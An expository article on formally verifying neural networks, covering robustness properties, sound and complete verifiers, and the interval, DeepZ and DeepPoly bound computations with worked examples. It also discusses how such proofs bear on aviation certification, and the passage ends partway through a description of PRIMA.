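# Formal verification of neural networks, the ERAN verifier, and the use of proofs in safety certification

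## What a verifier proves, and what would make the proof evidence of safety

Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically that the trained network meets a stated condition for every input in some region, including inputs that nobody has tried. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs, such as ERAN from ETH Zurich. Proofs about ordinary software already play a part in approving aircraft. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) dates this to a revision of the avionics software standard in the 2010s and attributes much of the growing interest in proofs about networks to the car and aviation industries. It is less clear whether a proof about a network can play the same part, because the proof covers one stated property and the authority has to judge a product.

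### The network as a function

For the purposes of proof, a network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of two kinds of step. The first is a weighted sum: multiply each incoming number by a fixed weight, add up the results and add a constant. The second is an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using weights set by training, and applies ReLU to the result. A layer is a row of neurons, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

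*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a nearly minimal example, a network with one input that computes f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Suppose an engineer needs to know that the output never exceeds 3 when x is between −1 and 1. The range contains infinitely many values, so the engineer can't test them all, but a short argument covers every one. If x is at most 1, then 2x + 1 is at most 3, and ReLU cannot raise it above 3. A verifier applies this kind of reasoning to every neuron of a real network, which is harder because the sums interact.

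Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a small program computed the factorial function, which he could do because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial. Nobody has such a definition of "picture of a cat", and Albarghouthi points out that people use deep learning for such tasks because they cannot write the definition down. They can instead write down a narrower condition that any acceptable network should meet, and try to prove that the network meets it.

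### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The standard condition is robustness, which requires that a tiny change to an input not change the network's answer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace it to work by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too small for a person to notice in an image could alter the prediction of even a highly accurate network. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. They also exist in the physical world, where light vandalism of a stop sign can be enough for a vehicle's vision system to miss it. Robustness can be specified without defining what a stop sign is. Because it applies to almost any classifier, it became the most studied property in the field.

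Its usual form is local robustness. Take an input x whose right class is y, write f_j for the score that the network gives to class j, and choose a perturbation radius ε. The network is locally robust at x if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for all } i:\quad f_y(x')>f_j(x') \text{ for every class } j\ne y.$$

The property holds if the right class keeps the highest score however the numbers in the input change, provided none changes by more than ε. The permitted inputs form a box centred on x. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) state the same property using the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the others. The margin must stay above zero everywhere in the box, so a verifier has one number to bound from below.

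A local robustness proof covers one input and its surroundings, so a thousand proofs cover only a thousand such regions. A designer would rather know that the network is robust around every input it could receive, but verifiers for that stronger property do not scale to networks of the same size. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the common practice is to check local robustness at a set of inputs and treat the result as an estimate.

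Local robustness is one case of a more general pattern. Let P be a condition on the inputs and Q a condition on the outputs. The verifier has to settle whether

$$\text{for every } x:\quad P(x)\Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

For local robustness, P confines x′ to the box and Q requires the correct class to get the highest score. Other choices of P and Q express quite different requirements. The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Its networks take five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and choose among five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". In one property, written by the engineers who designed the system, P is "the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards us" and Q is "the advice is not clear of conflict". Here P covers a whole range of flight situations, rather than small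 perturbations of an original image.

### What a failed search for errors leaves open

An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample. One is enough to refute the property, and checking it takes a single run of the network. Failing to find one does not prove that the property holds, because there are usually far too many possible inputs to test. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. At a radius of 2/255, each number may move up or down by two brightness levels, which gives it five possible values. The box around a single photograph can contain 5 to the power 3,072 images, a number with more than 2,100 digits.

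Testers search that box with adversarial attacks rather than sampling it blindly. An attack starts from some point in the box and repeatedly adjusts the input in whatever direction shrinks the margin fastest. Attacks find counterexamples well enough that many verifiers run one before attempting a proof, which takes more computation. But an attack can stop at a point where every small step increases the margin, and so miss a counterexample elsewhere in the box.

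Zhou and colleagues showed directly that a network can survive a very thorough attack and still lack the property. They trained 26 small networks and planted a counterexample in each of ten boxes per network. They trained each network to give wrong answers at the planted points but right answers at the nearby points that attacks kept finding. They then ran strong attacks on every box, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. In 206 of the 260 boxes, the attacks found no counterexample. The inputs had only 10 to 75 numbers, so high dimension does not explain the failures. In the two networks that they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, in boxes with a radius of 0.5 and 0.2. Because Zhou and colleagues designed these networks to defeat attacks, the results do not show how often attacks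 miss counterexamples in ordinary networks.

### Sound, complete, and the answer "unknown"

A verifier can return "verified", a counterexample, or "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) writes these answers as 1, −1 and 0.

A verifier is sound if it answers "verified" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. The formal definition in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound algorithm to return only genuine counterexamples and a complete one to finish in finite time for any network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve and does not make a verifier useful, since a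 program that always printed "unknown" would be sound.

Most verifiers give up completeness, at least at first, for speed. Instead of the exact smallest margin in the box, they compute a number guaranteed to be no greater than it. If the true smallest margin is 0.4, a verifier that computes a lower bound of 0.1 can return "verified", since the margin cannot fall below 0.1. A verifier that computes −0.2 has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it returns "unknown", even though the property holds. An incomplete verifier can therefore fail to verify a property that holds, but it never verifies one that doesn't. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) illustrates the effect with ERAN, which offers both a complete and an incomplete check. Users can call either one repeatedly to search for the largest radius at which a network is robust around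 a given input. With the complete check the search approaches the true radius, while with the incomplete check it can stop short.

Computed bounds can also be the starting point of a complete method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how verifiers use them in branch and bound, a procedure that splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each case separately until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. "Complete" here means that the method would decide every problem given unlimited time, so in practice it can run out of time without an answer.

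Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results from the field's annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. It gave no correct answer on the other 209. The organisers also entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then computes bounds once without splitting into cases, and returns "unknown" if neither step gives an answer. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85 per cent of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, about 27 per cent. The comparison is rough, since the organisers also recorded 14 incorrect results for SuperSimple, but it fits the pattern that simple methods are better at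 finding counterexamples than at proving properties.

### Two meanings of "certify"

Researchers and aviation authorities both speak of certifying, and they mean different things.

In the research literature, certifying an input means proving local robustness at that input, and no authority is involved. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness at a given radius. One image classifier in the 2026 competition has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54 per cent on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent at a radius of 2/255. Certified training is training that makes these proofs easier to obtain.

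For an authority, certification is a legal act. Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the European Union's law on civil aviation safety, defines it as recognition, after an appropriate assessment and through the issue of a certificate, that a person, product or other listed item complies with the applicable requirements (European Union Aviation Safety Agency [EASA], *Article 1*, 2018). A "product" is an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, and Article 11 makes the design of every product subject to certification (EASA, *SECTION I*, 2018). EASA would consider an onboard neural network as part of that design, along with the sensors that feed it and the equipment that acts on its output.

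From here on "certification" has only the authority's meaning, apart from the fixed terms "certified accuracy" and "certified training".

### The argument from proof to approval

How could a result in the researcher's sense support a decision in the authority's sense? Someone who offers a proof as evidence of safety relies, usually without spelling it out, on four premises:

1. A verifier can settle the property for a network of the size to be deployed.
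2. Its answer "verified" is true of the software that will run.
3. The property, over the inputs covered, expresses a safety requirement.
4. The authority accepts the proof as a means of compliance, that is, as a method of showing that a requirement is met.

The proof is evidence that the product meets that one requirement if and only if all four premises hold. This conclusion is modest because a product has many requirements.

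Premise 1 requires that a proof exist, since otherwise there is nothing to weigh. If an applicant's verifier runs out of time, the result is "unknown", which supports neither side, and a proof about a smaller substitute network does not cover the deployed one. Sceptics of verification tend to question this premise first. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that verification is out of reach beyond a few thousand neurons because the underlying problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that the work grows explosively in the worst case with every known method. However, the number of neurons may not be the right measure. The 2026 competition set 18 instances on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. They ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, and such problems can differ greatly in difficulty even on the same network.

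When the verifier answers "verified", its proof is about a mathematical object, typically a function over the real numbers that it has read from a file in an exchange format. The aircraft will run compiled code on a particular processor, with rounding at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues describe discrepancies between these versions of nominally the same network. Ordinary software has the same problem. Urban and Miné explain that a proof about source code does not apply to the binary program unless the compilation is certified too. The verifier is also a program and may contain errors. Premise 2 covers every difference between the object in the proof and the code on board.

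A proof can be correct and hold for the running code without showing that the system is safe. Premise 3 has to supply that link, from a statement about numbers within set bounds to a statement about harm in the world. A classifier that labels every image "runway" is locally robust around every picture of a runway, at any radius, but it would be unsafe for landing because it would also report runways where there are none. The ACAS Xu property is closer to a safety requirement, but it constrains only one piece of advice at one moment, while the requirement is that two aircraft do not collide over the following minute. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, in their initial guidance, ask for evidence of stable and robust behaviour across the entire operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system has to work.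 It adds that the proofs obtained so far cover selected properties and do not establish full agreement with the required behaviour.

Unlike the other premises, premise 4 depends on what an institution does. Engineers may use a proof they find convincing to choose between two designs without anyone's permission, but to count towards certification, the proof has to fit a method that the authority recognises. Regulation 2018/1139 provides for detailed technical standards, developed with standards bodies and industry, to serve as means of compliance. Such a standard exists for conventional avionics software, and it accepts formal proof provided the method is sound. If an authority has no equivalent for neural networks, an applicant with a correct and relevant proof could still have to show compliance in some other way.

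## Computing guaranteed bounds: intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly

For local robustness, premise 1 depends largely on how closely a verifier can bound the margin from below. Many verifiers compute that bound through abstract interpretation, a general theory of how to approximate what a program does. Urban and Miné credit it to Cousot and Cousot, who introduced it in the late 1970s. Avionics engineers use it through Astrée, an analyser that checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms. A trained network is a simpler kind of program, with no loops or pointers, but it is hard to analyse because it has many neurons and their values depend on each other.

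### Pushing a shape through the network

The verifier starts with a shape that contains the whole box of permitted inputs, rather than running the network on single inputs. For each layer, it computes a new shape that contains everything the layer can produce from points in the previous shape. The last shape therefore contains every output the network can produce from the box. If no point in that shape violates the property, the property holds for every input in the box.

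An abstract domain is the family of shapes that the verifier may use, such as boxes. Each domain needs a rule for carrying a shape through each kind of operation. Write γ(a) for the set of points in a shape a, f for the operation and f^# for the rule. The rule is sound if

$$f(\gamma(a))\subseteq\gamma(f^{\#}(a))\quad\text{for every shape } a.$$

Applying sound rules one after another gives a sound result for the whole network, because each new shape contains every value that the next step can produce from the previous shape. A designer can therefore prove each rule sound once and use it on networks of any depth.

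The final shape may also contain points that no input produces. If one of these spurious points violates the property, the verifier has to answer "unknown". How often that happens depends on the type of shape. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four points in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). An operation sends each point (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂), and the property requires the new first coordinate to be at least −2. The property holds, since the smallest value is −1. But the smallest box around the four points also contains (0, 3), whose new first coordinate is −3, so boxes fail to prove it. A zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides such as a parallelogram or a hexagon, fits the points more closely. The smallest value over the paper's zonotope is exactly −2, so the proof succeeds. General polyhedra, which can be any convex shape with flat sides,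 fit more closely still, but they need far more computation because the number of constraints can grow exponentially.

AI2 was the first system to apply this theory to deep neural networks, according to Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, and the *ERAN* repository of ETH Zurich's SRI Lab. Yang and colleagues also mention three earlier verifiers: a method for networks with a different activation function, and two solvers from 2017, Reluplex and Planet, that treat a ReLU network as a set of logical constraints.

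In one of AI2's test cases, 84 bright pixels in a picture of a handwritten 8 could each become brighter independently, allowing more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ pictures. A single zonotope represents exactly this set, and AI2 proved in one pass through the network that the network classifies every picture in it as an 8. Gehr and colleagues also compared domains on ten images from each of two standard datasets, at six levels of brightening. AI2 proved substantially more of the properties with zonotopes than with boxes.

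AI2 handles a ReLU by cutting the shape in two where the neuron's input changes sign. It sets the neuron to zero in the negative part, leaves the positive part unchanged, and encloses both parts in one new shape. The cut and the enclosure can each add spurious points, and the enclosure is slow to compute. DeepZ and DeepPoly, the two later domains from the same group, replace this procedure with a formula.

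### A network small enough to check by hand

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduce DeepPoly with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. Writing each weighted sum and each ReLU as a separate variable gives:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_3&=x_1+x_2, & x_4&=x_1-x_2,\\
x_5&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3), & x_6&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4),\\
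x_7&=x_5+x_6, & x_8&=x_5-x_6,\\
x_9&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_7), & x_{10}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_8),\\
x_{11}&=x_9+x_{10}+1, & x_{12}&=x_{10}.
\end{aligned}$$

Each of the two inputs can take any value in [−1, 1], like the pixels of a two-pixel picture. The outputs x₁₁ and x₁₂ are the scores of two classes. The property to verify is that x₁₁ exceeds x₁₂ for every input, so the network always chooses the same class.

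The network is small enough to find the right answer by algebra. If x₃ and x₄ are both positive, x₇ is their sum, 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, x₇ equals that one, which is again at most 2. If neither is, x₇ is 0. So the true range of x₇ is [0, 2]. Since x₇ is never negative, the next ReLU leaves it unchanged and x₉ = x₇. The term x₁₀ appears in both scores and cancels when one subtracts them:

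$$x_{11}-x_{12}=x_9+1.$$

The difference therefore lies between 1 and 3, and the property holds.

### Intervals

The simplest domain encloses each neuron's value in an interval [l, u] and records nothing else. Take a weighted sum y with constant b and weights wᵢ. Its smallest conceivable value uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight:

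$$l_y=b+\sum_{w_i>0}w_i l_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i u_i .$$

The upper end of a weighted sum's interval uses each input's upper end where the weight is positive and its lower end where the weight is negative. ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. For an unstable neuron, one whose input can be negative or positive within the region, the result is [0, u].

In the example, the intervals for x₃ and x₄, both [−2, 2], and for x₅ and x₆, both [0, 2], are exact. The error first appears at x₇, where adding the intervals for x₅ and x₆ gives [0, 4], twice the true width. x₇ could reach 4 only if x₅ and x₆ were both 2, but x₅ = 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, which makes x₄ and therefore x₆ zero. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track that x₅ and x₆ depend on the same inputs.

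The rest of the calculation gives x₉ the interval [0, 4], x₁₀ the interval [0, 2], x₁₁ the interval [1, 7] and x₁₂ the interval [0, 2]. The lower bound on x₁₁ − x₁₂ is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, and the answer is "unknown".

Intervals also give a lower bound of 1 here if the verifier merges the final subtraction into the last weighted sum before computing any bound, because x₁₀ then cancels. This works because the cancelling terms are in the last layer, with no ReLU between them and the subtraction. Merging does not tighten the bound on x₇, where a ReLU separates the sum from the inputs it depends on. For instance, intervals still could not prove that x₇ stays below 3.5.

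### Zonotopes in DeepZ

A zonotope keeps some record of shared dependence. It writes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of error terms:

$$x=c+a_1\varepsilon_1+a_2\varepsilon_2+\dots+a_p\varepsilon_p,\qquad \varepsilon_i\in[-1,1].$$

The error terms have unknown values, but a given error term has the same value wherever it appears. Two neurons that depend on the same input share its error term, and their dependence can cancel in a later sum. The range of x runs from c minus the sum of the absolute values |aᵢ| to c plus that sum. Weighted sums need no approximation: the verifier adds up the centres and the coefficients with the given weights. (On a computer these additions involve rounding, which an implementation has to allow for.)

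ReLU is not a weighted sum, so an unstable neuron needs an approximation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, give the rule that defines DeepZ. Plot the neuron's output against its input over [l, u]. The ReLU curve is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1. DeepZ encloses it between two parallel lines. With

$$\lambda=\frac{u}{u-l},$$

the upper line joins the two ends of the curve, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. The new neuron follows the line midway between the two, with a fresh error term that covers the distance to either side:

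$$y=\lambda x+\mu+\mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}},\qquad \mu=-\frac{ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

Any slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a pair of parallel lines around the curve, but Singh and colleagues choose λ = u/(u − l) because it minimizes the enclosed area. The area is (1 − λ)u(u − l) below this slope, which shrinks as λ increases, and λ(−l)(u − l) above it, which grows. If the input can't change sign, the rule is exact, with y = x for positive inputs and y = 0 otherwise.

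In the example the inputs are x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so x₃ = ε₁ + ε₂ and x₄ = ε₁ − ε₂. Both range over [−2, 2], which makes λ and μ equal to ½. The two ReLUs become

$$\begin{aligned}
x_5&=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\varepsilon_1+\tfrac12\varepsilon_2+\tfrac12\varepsilon_3,\\
x_6&=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\varepsilon_1-\tfrac12\varepsilon_2+\tfrac12\varepsilon_4.
\end{aligned}$$

When the verifier adds them, the ε₂ terms cancel:

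$$x_7=1+\varepsilon_1+\tfrac12\varepsilon_3+\tfrac12\varepsilon_4 .$$

The range of x₇ is 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3]. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3, but the lower bound has become worse, because the lower line in DeepZ's rule dips below zero on the left and admits negative outputs that no ReLU can produce. This has a further cost. Since the computed range of x₇ includes negative numbers, DeepZ has to treat the next ReLU as unstable although it is not, and adds another error term. With l = −1 and u = 3 the slope is ¾ and μ is ⅜, so that

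$$x_9=\tfrac98+\tfrac34\varepsilon_1+\tfrac38\varepsilon_3+\tfrac38\varepsilon_4+\tfrac38\varepsilon_5 .$$

The expression for x₁₀ appears in both outputs and cancels without special treatment, leaving x₉ + 1, which is at least 2.125 − 1.875 = 0.25. DeepZ therefore proves the property with a lower bound of 0.25, although the true minimum is 1.

The time each ReLU step takes grows in proportion to the number of error terms, and every neuron that the verifier treats as unstable adds one. A larger perturbation radius makes more neurons unstable, so the analysis becomes slower and less precise.

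### DeepPoly: two numbers and two lines for each neuron

DeepPoly drops the requirement that the two lines bounding an unstable ReLU be parallel. For each variable xᵢ, it stores numeric lower and upper bounds, lᵢ and uᵢ, as well as a lower and an upper bound that are linear expressions in earlier variables.

For a weighted sum, both linear expressions are the sum itself, so nothing is lost. For a ReLU whose input x is never negative, both are x, and for one whose input is never positive, both are 0. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], the upper line is again the one that joins the ends of the curve:

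$$y\le\frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

No straight line that stays above the curve lies lower than this one at any point of the range. Below the curve there are two natural candidates, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Together with the upper line they would form a triangle, the tightest convex shape around the curve. DeepPoly keeps only one of them, whichever leaves the smaller area:

- With y ≥ 0 the area is ½u(u − l). DeepPoly takes this line when u ≤ −l.
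- With y ≥ x the area is ½(−l)(u − l). DeepPoly takes this line when u > −l.

If DeepPoly uses y ≥ x as the lower constraint, it also sets the numeric lower bound to l, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The numeric interval has to contain every value between the two lines, and the line y = x goes down to l. Singh and colleagues need this consistency for their rules to be efficient.

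Keeping both lower lines would be more precise at each neuron, but the number of lower bounds would grow exponentially. A sum of two unstable neurons would have four possible lower bounds, one for each combination of lines, and a sum of p such neurons with positive weights would have 2ᵖ.

The areas give a rough comparison of the domains. For an input range of [−2, 2], intervals enclose the curve in a rectangle of area 8, while DeepZ's parallelogram and DeepPoly's triangle both have area 4. Over [−1, 3], the areas are 12 for intervals, 3 for DeepZ and 2 for DeepPoly. DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's, and it is smaller whenever the input range is not symmetric about zero.

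However, a smaller area at each neuron does not guarantee tighter bounds in later layers. In the example network, the true range of x₅ − ½x₃, which a network can compute if it has a connection that skips a layer, is [0, 1]. DeepZ finds this range exactly because its expression for x₅ contains ½x₃ and the two cancel. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −1 whichever lower line it uses. Results on real networks are also mixed. On a digit classifier in the SRI Lab's published results, DeepZ proved robustness for 79 per cent of the test images at a radius of 0.2, against 78 per cent for DeepPoly. At a radius of 0.3, the figures were 37 per cent for DeepZ and 43 per cent for DeepPoly.

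### Backsubstitution

The linear bounds are useful because the verifier can chain them together. To find the upper numeric bound of x₇, DeepPoly starts from x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and replaces each neuron by its own upper line. Both x₃ and x₄ range over [−2, 2], so the upper lines are ½x₃ + 1 and ½x₄ + 1. It then replaces x₃ and x₄ by their definitions:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_7&=x_5+x_6\\
&\le\left(\tfrac12x_3+1\right)+\left(\tfrac12x_4+1\right)\\
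&=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+2\\
&=x_1+2\\
&\le 3.
\end{aligned}$$

This procedure is called backsubstitution. The verifier replaces variables with numbers only in the last step, after x₂ has cancelled. If it had inserted the numeric bounds of x₅ and x₆ at the start, it would have obtained 2 + 2 = 4, the same result as with intervals.

To compute a lower bound, DeepPoly replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. For an upper bound, it does the reverse. For example, x₈ = x₅ − x₆ is at least 0 − (½x₄ + 1), which equals −½x₁ + ½x₂ − 1 and is at least −2.

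For both x₅ and x₆, the two areas are equal because u = −l = 2, and Singh and colleagues take the lower line 0. This gives x₇ a lower bound of zero, and DeepPoly obtains the interval [0, 3] for it. The next ReLU is therefore stable, so DeepPoly sets x₉ = x₇ with no further loss of precision. Only x₁₀ needs another approximation, 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ ½x₈ + 1.

Backsubstitution then gives x₁₁ the range [1, 5.5] and x₁₂ the range [0, 2]. Comparing these two ranges would fail just as intervals did, with a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1. DeepPoly instead introduces the difference as a new variable, x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂, and applies backsubstitution to that:

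$$x_{13}=x_9+x_{10}+1-x_{10}=x_9+1=x_7+1=x_5+x_6+1\ \ge\ 0+0+1=1 .$$

The lower bound of 1 is the true minimum, and it proves that x₁₁ always exceeds x₁₂. The results for the three domains compare as follows:

| Variable | True range | Intervals | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₅, x₆ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇ | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] |
| x₈ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
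| x₉ | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 3] |
| x₁₁ | [1, 5] | [1, 7] | [−0.25, 5.5] | [1, 5.5] |
| x₁₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | [1, 3] | [−1, 7] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] |

The proof depends on how DeepPoly breaks the tie. If it had used y ≥ x for both x₅ and x₆, which is also sound and equally permitted by the smaller-area rule, the lower bound of x₇ would have been x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, whose minimum is −2. DeepPoly would then have treated the ReLU after x₇ as unstable, with an input range of [−2, 3], and the same rule would have led it to use y ≥ x there as well. The final lower bound would have been 2x₁ + 1, whose minimum is −1, and DeepPoly would have returned "unknown".

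### What backsubstitution costs

Intervals and zonotopes need only one pass from the inputs to the outputs, while DeepPoly works back to the inputs from every weighted sum. If the widest of L layers has n neurons, each step back through a layer takes up to about n² multiplications. One bound requires up to L steps, so it takes on the order of n²L multiplications. Computing bounds for up to n neurons in each of L layers then takes on the order of n³L². Doubling the width of every layer can therefore multiply the work by eight, and doubling the depth by four.

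The bounds within a layer don't depend on each other, so they can be computed in parallel, and a later implementation called GPUPoly does this on graphics processors. A user can also stop the substitution a few layers back and insert numeric bounds there. The resulting bounds are still sound and take less computation, but they are usually looser. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes such stopping rules as a way to trade precision against computation.

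CROWN, another verifier from the same period, works in nearly the same way. Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) count it among DeepPoly's variants in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*. Both give each neuron a linear lower and a linear upper bound, and both tighten the numeric bounds by working back through the network. Versions can differ in the lower line they use for an unstable neuron, since any line y ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1 is sound. The description of DeepPoly in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, for instance, always uses α = 0 and leaves out the smaller-area rule. Many later verifiers build on such linear bounds, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition.

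### A true property that DeepPoly cannot prove

A single unstable neuron can be enough to make DeepPoly fail to verify a true property. Yang and colleagues give an example with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two outputs, y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5). The property is that y₂ exceeds y₁, and it holds because y₂ − y₁ is always at least 0.5. Only the first ReLU is unstable, with an input range of [−2, 2]. DeepPoly's lower bound on y₂ − y₁ is −0.5, which it reaches at x₁ = x₂ = −1. The unstable ReLU's input and true output are both 0 at that point, but DeepPoly's linear upper bound allows an output of 1, which lowers the computed difference from 0.5 to −0.5.

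In the network from Singh and colleagues, x₇ never exceeds 2, so the property that x₇ stays below 2.5 holds. DeepPoly returns "unknown" because its best upper bound on x₇ is x₁ + 2, which equals 3 when x₁ = 1. This bound is loose because the upper lines for x₅ and x₆ cannot both be exact when x₁ = 1. At x₂ = 1, the line for x₅ correctly gives 2, but the line for x₆ gives 1 where the true value is 0. At x₂ = 0, both lines give 1.5 where the true values are 1. The two errors add up to 1 for every x₂ from −1 to 1.

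Choosing different lower lines would not tighten the upper bound on x₇, because that bound uses only the upper lines, which are already as low as straight lines over [−2, 2] can be. DeepZ gives the same upper bound of 3. To prove that x₇ stays below 2.5, a verifier has to analyze x₅ and x₆ together or divide the inputs into cases.

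## Removing the error that simple bounds leave

In the example network, x₇ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a maximum of 2, but DeepPoly and DeepZ compute an upper bound of 3, so they cannot prove that x₇ stays below 2.5. Later methods prove it by adding constraints that relate the two neurons or by splitting the problem into cases.

### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

DeepPoly keeps only one of the two possible lower lines for each unstable neuron. An obvious improvement is to keep both. For x₅, whose input x₃ ranges over [−2, 2], this gives

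$$x_5\ge 0,\qquad x_5\ge x_3,\qquad x_5\le\tfrac12x_3+1 .$$

These constraints are known as the triangle relaxation. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits them to Ehlers, who proposed them in 2017. They form a linear program together with the corresponding constraints for x₆, the definitions of x₃ and x₄, and the input box. In a linear program, a solver maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Solvers find the exact maximum efficiently, so any remaining error comes from the relaxation.

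The maximum of x₇ in this program is still 3, because the constraints allow x₅ and x₆ to be 1.5 each when x₃ and x₄ are both 1.

Every sound convex relaxation of x₅ in terms of x₃ alone must allow x₅ = 1.5 when x₃ = 1. The ReLU curve contains the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), and a convex shape that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, which here includes (1, 1.5). The same argument applies to x₄ and x₆, so the bound on x₇ cannot fall below 3.

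Salman and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. For ReLU networks, DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and many other verifiers all approximate the same linear program, so none of them can give a tighter bound than the linear program's exact solution. The limit also covers verifiers that work on the dual problem, searching for multipliers that prove a bound rather than for the worst input.

To see how much the limit matters in practice, they solved the linear program exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They had to solve separate programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some of the results for a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The robust error is the percentage of test images for which the classifier mislabels at least one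 permitted input, which may be the original image itself.

| Training | Radius | Robust error, from exact method | Upper bound, triangle relaxation | Upper bound, faster approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Certified training | 0.1 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

In the first two rows, the exact method gives only a range because it reached its one-hour time limit on some images. Solving the linear program exactly lowered the faster method's bound by about ten percentage points but left it far above that range. For the network with certified training, the triangle relaxation came within three points of the exact error. The single-neuron limit therefore matters much more for networks that were not trained for verification.

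### Constraints that link neurons

The linear program overestimates x₇ because it bounds x₅ and x₆ separately, although both depend on the same inputs. Since x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ and x₃ − x₄ = 2x₂, both the sum and the difference lie between −2 and 2. This is equivalent to |x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 2, so the possible pairs (x₃, x₄) fill a diamond, not the whole square that their separate ranges suggest. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, which gives

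$$x_5+x_6\le|x_3|+|x_4|\le 2 .$$

This one constraint proves that x₇ stays below 2.5.

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, a general way to find such constraints. The verifier kPoly combines it with DeepPoly. k-ReLU takes a group of k neurons in one layer and computes the convex hull of their inputs and outputs, the smallest convex shape that contains every possible combination. With k inputs and k outputs, the hull has 2k dimensions. Finding it exactly takes a lot of computation, which limits the size and number of the groups.

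Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replaced the exact hull with a faster, slightly larger approximation. PRIMA proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons.
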